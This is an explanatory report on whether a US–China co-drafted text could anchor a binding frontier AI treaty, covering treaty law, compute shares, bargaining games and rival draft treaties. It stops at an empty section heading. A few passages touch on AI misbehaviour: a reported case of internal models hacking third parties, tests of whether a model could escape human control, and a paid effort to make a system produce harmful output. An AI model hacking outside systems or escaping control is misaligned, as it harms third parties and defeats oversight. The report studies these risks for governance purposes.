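# Whether a US–China co-drafted text could anchor a binding frontier AI agreement

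## What is being proposed?

The United States and China would first agree between themselves on rules for frontier AI (the most capable AI systems), then open the text to every other state. The idea borrows from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose wording the United States and the Soviet Union largely worked out before other governments negotiated on it.

The US and Chinese governments have not published a co-drafted text. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue about the technology in November. The proposal goes further, calling for rules that bind both states and that others can join.

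### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the training that produces them. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays, a general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Because the most capable models change every few months, a legal text needs a rule for identifying the models it covers rather than a fixed list.

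The usual rule is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It applies to models above a set amount, called a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2×10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as much. Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny in 2024, and expected governments to raise it over time so that it would cover only a handful of systems.

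Governments use computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, because they often learn of its abilities only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. Belfield concedes that the case for this measure weakens if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. As long as the measure works, regulators can concentrate on what Belfield estimates to be the five to ten biggest companies in the world, and a treaty on frontier AI looks at least manageable.

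### How a treaty comes about

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the treaty that sets out the rules for making treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains the vocabulary.

Negotiators first draft a treaty's text and then adopt it, which settles its form and content. Between two states, both must consent to adoption. An international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If the United States and China submit their draft to a conference of all states, they will have two votes, and the law of treaties will not protect their wording from amendment. Their protection is political, because a frontier AI treaty that neither of them joined would have little to govern.

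The next step is signature, which does not yet bind a state if the treaty requires ratification. By signing, the state confirms that the text is final and shows that it is willing to continue the process. It must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government can win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. States may instead agree that signature alone will bind them, as they do in most routine bilateral treaties.

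A state that did not help negotiate a treaty can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or the states concerned agree to it. A US–China treaty with no accession clause would therefore stay closed to other states until both countries agreed to admit them. A joining state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters certain provisions as they apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

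The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have joined. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of states to consent first, and some also require particular kinds of state to be among them. An AI treaty could require both the United States and China to consent, which would reassure other states but also give each of the two a veto over whether the treaty takes effect. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force about twenty months later, on 5 March 1970 (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

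From then on, the parties must perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent, so two governments cannot bind other countries on their own, however large their share of the industry.

### Treaties and political commitments

Governments also make each other promises that have no legal force. These political commitments can look much like treaties, with numbered paragraphs and a signing ceremony, and a document's title does not reliably show which kind it is. In 1984 the United Kingdom and China settled the future of Hong Kong in a "Joint Declaration", which the United Nations guide classes as a treaty. The guide's example of a declaration that only states aspirations is the Rio Declaration of 1992.

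Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the states meant it to create legal rights and duties. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now drafting guidance on how to tell. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee. Under these conclusions, a clause saying the document is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show the states' intention, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers must weigh the various signs of intention together, case by case, and may not always find a common intention. The conclusions are provisional, and the Commission has yet to settle its list of signs.

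Fife also mentions that states joining an agreement after its adoption may not share the intention of those that wrote it. Two governments might both regard their AI text as a political promise, while a dozen later participants might sign it believing it was legally binding. A US–China draft that left its legal status vague, perhaps to make signing easier, would create this problem once other states could join.

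The recent summits included promises of the lighter kind. In Shenzhen in November 2026, the two presidents shared the view that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. Their statement is hard to read as a legal duty. CBS News reported that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications. It is less clear whether that would be binding, since states use the title for both binding and non-binding documents, and only the wording and circumstances could settle it.

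In this report, a "binding agreement" is one that creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. Governments can usually conclude political commitments faster, and often without a vote in the legislature, but a government that drops one breaks a promise without violating international law. Treaties constrain governments more. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

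### The great-power-first sequence

The proposal copies a sequence in which the strongest states draft a treaty, other states negotiate changes, and then all may join. With the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the wording, other governments pressed for amendments, and the United Nations General Assembly commended the result and asked the depositary governments, which keep a treaty's official documents, to open it for signature. Any state could sign, and any that had not signed before the treaty entered into force could accede later. For AI, Washington and Beijing would first agree on matters such as which training runs to cover and how to check them. Other governments would then amend the draft and decide whether to join.

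Belfield uses "an NPT for AI" differently, to mean a pact among the United States and its allies, who would refuse to sell advanced AI chips to any state whose AI regulation had not passed international inspection. The pact would build on export controls aimed mainly at China, and Belfield thinks it more likely than not that the inspecting agency would leave China out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an illustrative draft treaty, draws on the NPT more narrowly, citing it as a precedent for leaving the details of inspection to separate agreements with each country.

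Not all proposals start from the NPT. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds the closest precedent in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their capacity to launch nuclear weapons and accepted detailed verification of each other's compliance. The treaty is a good model for the first half of the sequence, but it offers no model for the second because it was a bargain between two rivals about their own arsenals, and other countries were not invited to join.

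### Three meanings of "anchor"

To say that a US–China text could anchor a wider agreement is to say one of three quite different things.

"Anchor" could mean three things here. The two states might supply the wording, with other governments adopting their definitions, thresholds and inspection clauses in a treaty that Washington and Beijing may or may not join. They might instead supply the first binding commitments, by accepting legal duties before other states take on the same or matching ones. Or they might supply momentum, by showing that agreement is possible, and negotiators elsewhere, such as at the United Nations, would write their own text.

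A US–China text could supply wording for a widely ratified treaty without binding either country, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that the two governments agree on a four-page text. Each promises to notify the other before a company on its territory begins a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and to admit inspectors to the data centre. Both presidents sign, subject to ratification. Two years later a UN conference adopts a convention that copies the definition of a training run and the notification clause almost word for word, and sixty states ratify it. The US Senate, whose consent the president needs for a formal treaty, never votes on either document, and China withholds its own ratification in response.

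The four-page US–China text has been as useful a source of wording as its drafters could have hoped, but it has failed as a source of commitments. Sixty states have promised to report training runs, but hardly any of them hosts such runs. The United States and China, which host most of them, have signed the original text but not joined it. For now, they are only obliged not to defeat its object and purpose, and either can end that duty by announcing that it will not join.

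The opposite failure is just as easy to imagine. Both states ratify the treaty and the inspections go well, but no other country wants to join because no other country helped write the terms. The treaty would then work between the two countries, and might be valuable, but it would not anchor a wider agreement.

The supply of first commitments matters most here because the question is whether a *binding* agreement could result. Shared wording would still help, because it would spare later negotiators years of argument over definitions. Momentum is the weakest of the three claims. It is also the hardest to check, because even if a UN treaty followed a US–China summit, it would be difficult to show that the summit had caused it.

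### Four tests

Whether the sequence could work for AI depends on four things, and it can break down at any of them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts an argument by the researcher Boudreaux that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would look like. AI may not have to follow the same sequence, but each side would still need to believe that restraint by both leaves it safer than a lead would. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News.

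The two states then have to be able to bind their own companies, because a treaty places its duties on states, while private firms do much of the training. Existing domestic rules only partly achieve this. In The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public. Those rules cover training data and algorithms, but they would seem not to apply to a model that a firm trained and kept for its own use. The Chinese framework that deals with models deceiving their evaluators is only guidance. In the United States, placing independent evaluators inside AI companies during training is so far a proposal, not federal regulation.

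The agreement also has to remain effective despite developers in other countries. Firms there could train their own frontier models or build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and modify. How serious this is depends largely on whether frontier training stays as expensive as Belfield assumed. If the five to ten companies become fifty, in twenty countries, an agreement between two governments would cover a smaller share of frontier development.

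Other states also have to ratify or accede to a text whose terms two powers wrote first. Arrangements built around a club of technologically advanced states risk hardening the division between members and outsiders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* records the same criticism of the nuclear regime. Governments that have spent decades objecting to a nuclear treaty with two classes of member may be reluctant to join another such treaty.

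How much each test matters depends on what the text is meant to achieve. Its wording could spread even if neither government bound any company, as in the invented case above. A binding agreement that restrains frontier AI needs to pass all four tests.

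## Why begin with two states?

People who want the United States and China to draft first argue that the two countries hold most of what an agreement would regulate, and that two governments can settle a text faster than two hundred. They also argue that each would have to trust only one serious rival, and that other states would follow once both had committed. These last two claims depend heavily on how concentrated frontier AI is.

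### The two countries' share

Press reports put the two countries' share of the world's frontier computing power at about 90%. The figure probably comes from a dataset that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps on AI supercomputers, the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run models. According to Epoch AI, the United States hosted about three quarters of these clusters' combined performance in May 2025, and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that presents the dataset, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity remotely.

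Later counts give lower totals. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production to estimate shares by where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner instead. For models, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts "notable" releases, which Epoch AI picks by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations.

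| Measure | Date | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 90% |
| Computing power of AI chips, by destination (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 82% |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | over 75% |
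| Notable models released (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 50 | 30 | at most 80 of 95 |

The ownership figures understate the US share because they cover only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They also understate China's share because they leave out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

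ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute, including smuggled chips and remote access. It estimated about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with confidence only to within an order of magnitude. That would be about a sixth of Stanford HAI's worldwide total of 17.1 million, but the two counts use different methods and the ratio is rough.

The measure closest to "frontier" is the computation used to train leading models. The writer Dror Poleg calculated from Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 that the two countries account for nearly all of it. His calculation also relies on estimates, because US developers have stopped reporting their training compute. The 90% figure is fair for the clusters Epoch AI knew about in 2025, but "over 80%" is a safer description of computing power in 2026.

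Adding the two shares together hides how unequal they are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports Epoch AI figures showing that the US share of newly supplied computing power rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. The case for including China therefore rests more on its models than on its chips. China released 30 notable models in 2025, while South Korea, in third place, released five.

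Forecasts suggest that the concentration will last for some years, though they are little more than informed guesses. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, predicted that the United States would have 80% in that year and China 15%, which would leave 5% for everyone else. He also said that the United States had only half of the world's computing power in 2025, which is well below Epoch AI's estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the total and other countries outside the United States and China about 11%, which would leave those two with about 84%.

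### The cost of bargaining

Among *n* negotiating states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, since each state can pair with *n* − 1 others and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice. Two states make one pair, ten make 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528. Each pair could disagree about, for example, where to set a compute threshold or whose inspectors may enter a data centre.

No conference holds 18,528 separate negotiations, because governments form blocs, a chair circulates a single draft, and a two-thirds vote can override a minority. If the 193 states sorted themselves into eight blocs, only 28 pairs would remain, plus the negotiations within each bloc. The formula shows how quickly the room for disagreement grows, not how long the talks would take.

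Keeping the number of parties small may matter more after signature than before it. Aaron Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, point out that an agreement can respond fastest when few parties have to approve a change. Their illustrative draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, and would have the United States and China govern the agreement at first.

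By their own figures, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to drop to roughly 10<sup>24</sup> within four years to cover models of the same ability. A treaty that needed a worldwide conference for every adjustment would fall behind.

Still, limiting negotiations to two states makes them easy only if those two can agree. Belgium and the Netherlands could probably settle a text on frontier AI within a month, but it would govern very little. The United States and China have the frontier AI capacity that would make a text matter, but they lack trust in each other. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that officials should use the bilateral talks to exchange technical practices,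 not to seek a binding treaty or even shared norms. They think red lines might come later, after a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* in September 2026 also identified distrust as an obstacle.

Starting with two states also postpones some of the bargaining until other governments seek amendments. Amending a finished draft is easier than writing one from nothing, but any concession the United States and China made to those governments could reopen the deal between the two.

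### Trusting one rival or nine

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a state might find it easier to restrain itself alongside one rival than many. Suppose each state either restrains its frontier developers or lets them race. Restraint is worth 4 to a state if every other state also restrains its developers, and 0 if any state lets them race. Racing is worth 2 whatever the others do.

If there is one rival and it complies with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average, which beats the 2 from racing when *p* is above 50%. If there are nine rivals that decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is *p*<sup>9</sup>. Restraint then beats racing only if 4*p*<sup>9</sup> is greater than 2, which requires each rival to be more than about 93% likely to comply.

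A government that gave each rival a 90% chance of complying would be unusually trusting. It would hold back if it faced only one such rival, because its expected payoff from restraint would be 3.6. If it faced nine, the chance that all of them would comply would fall to 39% and the expected payoff to about 1.55, so it would race.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A state that expects the others to comply has no wish to cheat, so it races out of fear that they won't. A treaty with good verification can remove much of that fear by giving each side evidence of what the other is doing. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that each power may refuse to regulate AI for fear of giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty is the classic remedy for such a coordination problem.

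The remedy depends on what a state would gain by racing while its rival held back. In the example that gain is 2, the same as when both race. If it were 3, restraint would be the better choice only if the rival were at least 67% likely to comply. If it were 5, racing would be better whether the rival complied (5 against 4) or not (2 against 0), so no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which arises here whenever the gain exceeds 4, and a treaty can solve it only by changing the payoffs.

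Catching cheats quickly is one way to change them. Suppose states earn these payoffs every year, and inspectors discover a secret training programme after one year, so the other side then races too. Over two years, the cheat earns 5 and then 2, for a total of 7. A state that complied alongside a compliant rival would earn 8, so cheating leaves a state worse off. But cheating would still be the better choice if a year's head start gave the cheat a permanent lead, because retaliation would come too late.

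Which of the two games the United States and China are playing depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think the technology is. Scher and his co-authors believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the winner of the race. On that view, a country would gain little by racing while its rival held back, and assurance of the rival's restraint would be enough. But they also accept that a developer who managed to control such a system might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A president who expected that outcome would rank winning above mutual restraint.

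Bessent said the United States must stay ahead "because if we get behind, nothing else matters." The fear of holding back while the other side races is present in both games, so the remark can't be used to tell them apart. Doing so would require knowing whether Washington would rather have a lead over a restrained China or have both sides restrain themselves.

States can also make some promises without needing assurance from each other. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government's restraint depended on the other's, since each thought the policy wise for its own reasons. Agreements like this are easy to reach because they require a state to do only what it would do anyway, whereas a limit on training runs would require more.

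The comparison between one rival and nine has its own weakness, because the other eight still matter when the United States drafts with only one. Suppose a US–China treaty with strict inspections raised American confidence in China from 90% to 99%, while confidence in each of the eight other capable states stayed at 90%. Restraint would be worth about 1.7 to the United States, up from 1.55 but still less than the 2 from racing. The two-state calculation holds only while nobody else can build frontier models, or while those who can are too far behind to change the result.

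But it may be too pessimistic to assume that the others decide independently. Smaller developers might be much more willing to hold back once they saw the two leaders do so.

### Would other states follow?

Scher and his co-authors argue that a coalition including the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states, because of the two countries' geopolitical influence and their lead in AI. Members could offer newcomers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turn to economic sanctions if that failed. Scher and his colleagues believe such a coalition could either bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

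The United States and China could plausibly induce other states to join. A government with no realistic prospect of building its own frontier model gives up little by promising not to build one, and reliable access to chips and data centres could be worth a great deal to it. A state that refused a joint offer from both powers also could not turn to a rival patron, as states often did during the Cold War.

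The prediction, though, assumes a coalition that is "very ASI-concerned" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and the authors concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also expect other governments to sign once those governments understand the risks better. But a government could study the same evidence and decide that the danger is remote, or that dependence on American and Chinese AI is the more pressing danger.

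The two powers would also have to reward and punish other countries together for years. At present the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China itself. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep those export controls out of the bilateral talks, whereas the South China Morning Post article expressed the hope that a deal would replace them with controls on equal terms. Until the two governments settle that question, it is hard to see how they could jointly run a system that decides which other countries get chips. If they fell out, a reluctant state could again play one against the other.

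The article was more confident than Scher and his co-authors. It said the rest of the world would follow once China and the United States led, but gave no reason.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The shares in computing power and models show that a treaty restraining frontier AI needs both countries, because if either stayed out, a large part of frontier development would continue as before. The same data give reason to doubt that the two would be enough. By Epoch AI's count of chip destinations, about 18% of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China, nearly twice China's 10%. If China's share is large enough to make it indispensable, the other countries' combined share is hard to dismiss. The comparison is not quite fair, because many countries divide that 18% and US companies may own part of it, but enough would remain to matter if even one of those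 countries concentrated its share on a single project.

The two countries also do not control the supply of chips by themselves. According to Stanford HAI, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a system for tracking or withholding chips would need Taiwan's cooperation. Within the United States, companies own most of the computing power, and Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the frontier laboratories hold most of the ability to develop new models and much of the knowledge of their weaknesses.

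Scher and his co-authors make the strongest claims for a US–China coalition, but they agree that the two countries would not be enough. They estimate that a US–China deal without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Their proposal therefore depends on the argument that such a deal would attract other states. Two years might be enough if those states joined quickly.

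The United States and China would be indispensable to a treaty even if they did not write its first draft alone. They could negotiate with a dozen other governments from the first day, and their share of computing power would still give them a veto. The case for letting them draft alone is that two states can move faster and that it is difficult to build trust among many rivals at once. Both reasons weaken if the states left out of the drafting later refuse to join.

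## What would the text contain?

Whether other states join will depend largely on what the text requires of them, and the published proposals differ widely. The most demanding would ban most frontier training and open every large data centre to inspectors. A conditional treaty would let training continue until models came close to a danger threshold. Under the least demanding proposals, governments would only warn each other of incidents and compare how they test models.

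A single training run shows how far apart these proposals are. Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by Scher and three co-authors, puts the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at about that level. The company's budget is a quarter of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. At the draft's assumed speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would finish the run in about six days.

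### A ban with inspectors

Under this draft, a company may do any training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, its government must notify a new Coalition Technical Body in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and the company may use only methods on an approved list. Governments must prohibit any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

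The company's run is five times over the limit, so its government would have to forbid it. The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but either Washington or Beijing could veto an exception. The draft caps later training of an existing model at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per run and, read literally, sets no limit on the total, so the company could reach the same total with one run just under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP followed by forty-odd runs just under 10<sup>23</sup>. But both sets of inspectors would have to approve each run, and they would presumably notice.

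The company could still use gpt-oss-120B itself. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and his co-authors accept that nobody can recall the published models, so they restrict only further training.

Like this draft, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger. It suggests that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case (a developer's reasoned argument that its system is safe), but says the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for that.

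Since better algorithms would weaken any limit on computation, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest, partly by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but they acknowledge it would work less well against a handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers.

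### Checking what states declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds its framework partly on that practice. For AI, a complete declaration would list every large group of chips, and a correct one would truthfully describe what those chips are doing.

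Scher and his co-authors would require governments to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, and ten years to complete the company's run. Governments would update their register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

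Large clusters are easy to find, because satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size, waste heat and power lines. Satellites are of little use for a cluster of 100, so governments would have to rely more on sales records, informants and investigations of the black market. The draft gives states 120 days to find and register everything above the limit. But the timetable in an appendix allows until the second year for the smallest clusters, so either the deadline or the limit looks unrealistic.

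To check declarations, inspectors would stay at the declared sites, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a declared computation to see whether it gave the same result. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables would let a company serve its customers but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

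Chips that monitor their own use might eventually replace many of these visits, but the paper estimates that secure versions need another two to five years of development. The paper would also allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, though it concedes that other parties might consider this unfair.

### Two governments or fifteen

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training limits and much of the same wording, but spreads power more widely.

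| | Scher and his co-authors | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Most council decisions | Consensus | Majority |
| Exceptions above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Technical body, subject to either member's veto | Two thirds of the council |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Consensus | Majority |
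| Runs from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Agency approval, assumed after 30 days' silence unless the agency extends the review |
| Amendments | Consensus of the council | No party objects |
| Regular budget | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions |

A council of two could amend the whole treaty in an afternoon if both members agreed, whereas any party to the website draft could block an amendment. In both drafts, the head of the technical staff can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

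A council of fifteen states may act faster than a council of two when the two powers disagree. The larger council can vote on a technical change after a day without consensus, while the smaller one would be deadlocked. Suppose China suspected that an American company was training a banned model at a hidden site. Under the draft by Scher and his co-authors, the United States could veto the inspection. China would then have to rely on its own intelligence and the information that the technical body must share with both powers.

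Under the website draft, a majority could send inspectors to an American data centre even if the United States objected, because the five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. Other states would probably find this fairer, but it also gives the United States and China a reason not to join.

The smaller council is much harder to defend to other countries. A Brazilian university planning a medical model at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and both governments would receive information about the run. Brazil could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. This comes close to a condominium, or joint rule by two powers, over a matter that concerns everyone. Scher and his co-authors defend the arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies, and they expect other states to bargain for seats.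 The website draft instead gives all parties a vote in an annual conference that sets policy and elects ten council members.

Neither draft has an article on accession or entry into force, although both set deadlines that run from the day the treaty takes effect. Under the law of treaties, a treaty without an entry-into-force rule normally takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound. Two ratifications would be enough for a text negotiated by two states, but if 150 states had negotiated it, one reluctant government could hold up the rest. Both drafts leave many details to later annexes, but a text meant to anchor a wider agreement would need to settle who can join and when it takes effect.

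### Force against states outside the treaty

The website draft also allows the use of force, in an article that Scher and his co-authors repeat almost word for word. Any party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state, whether or not it has joined, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or seek regime change, and it must publicly name its targets and state when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

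The council reviews such an action, but the party taking it needs no prior permission. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also tells parties to assume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A six-day run of 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a country that never signed, and so never accepted the limit or the assumption, could therefore become grounds for an air strike.

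The paper argues that an explicit warning deters better than an implied one. This argument will persuade only governments that already share the paper's view of superintelligence. Other governments could read the article as permission for the strongest states to attack their data centres.

### A treaty that waits for danger

The South China Morning Post article proposed a treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to being able to cause a global threat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also recommends a conditional treaty. Some AI companies have adopted similar "if-then" policies, promising additional precautions if a model reaches a specified level of ability.

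The company's training run would probably go ahead, since models trained with similar amounts of computation are already in public use. It might face restrictions if tests showed, for example, that new training methods had made the model able to escape human control.

Under the South China Morning Post proposal, a global network of AI safety institutes would decide whether a model was safe. The institutes are mostly government bodies that study and test AI systems. A network already exists, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that its initial members did not include China, which would have to join. Governments would make developers cooperate by controlling their access to computing power. The article does not specify a danger threshold, a test or a voting rule.

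A voting rule that let a finding by either the American or the Chinese institute stop a training run would allow each country to hold back the other's companies. If both institutes had to agree, either could protect its own country's developers. A panel from other countries might break the tie, but both powers would then have to accept its judgement on their most valuable companies.

The tests are also unreliable. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, no single tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty body relying on the first result would have thought the system safer than it was.

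Small error rates also add up. If tests caught each dangerous model 95% of the time and their errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten dangerous models passed.

Supporters of a conditional treaty argue that it deals with uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive. If those systems are ten years away, governments give up little in the meantime. Scher and his co-authors object that there may be no clear warning, and that by the time a test reveals the danger, the model already exists. Their objection is strongest if the institutes test only finished models. Tests during training would help only if someone had the authority to stop the run.

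A conditional treaty might also require more work at the start than it appears to. Governments cannot cut off a developer's computing power at short notice unless they already know where the chips are and who uses them. They would need to build much of the tracking system years before using it.

### Notice, tests and definitions

The thinnest version comes from proposals for the bilateral talks. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggested five results for the September dialogue:

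- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a regular working group on slowing frontier development
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The presidents agreed on an incident channel that month. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical officials to compare how they test models before release and reduce the risks they find. They suggest starting with cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The exchange might also include a promise by each side to contact the other when something urgent happens.

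Neither proposal is for a treaty, and the Center for American Progress warned against expecting one from the September talks. Still, the two governments could turn these ideas into a short binding text requiring each to report serious incidents, have certain models tested before release and use the agreed definitions. But MacCarthy and Schonander value the exchange partly because neither side has to make concessions, and legal duties would turn it into a negotiation.

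Definitions might be the hardest part of the text. Chinese state television said before the talks that the two sides must distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later, but even "loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese discussions. Each government also has a reason to call its rival's best model a threat and its own a commercial product.

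Under such a text, the company could complete its run of 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without telling either government. It would have to test the model before release, but could still release it after a bad result unless the text separately banned that. If the model broke into another organisation's computers, the company's government would have to notify the other side.

Requiring notice of incidents matters because release tests can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. A rule that required tests only before public release could have missed those models. But without inspectors, a government could hide an incident or report it late, and the other government might learn of it only from the victim.

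A thin text would be much easier for other states to join. A country with no frontier developers would have to do little under it and would benefit from early warnings. The text could also supply definitions for a later treaty, though it would do almost nothing to restrain training.

### Building up in stages

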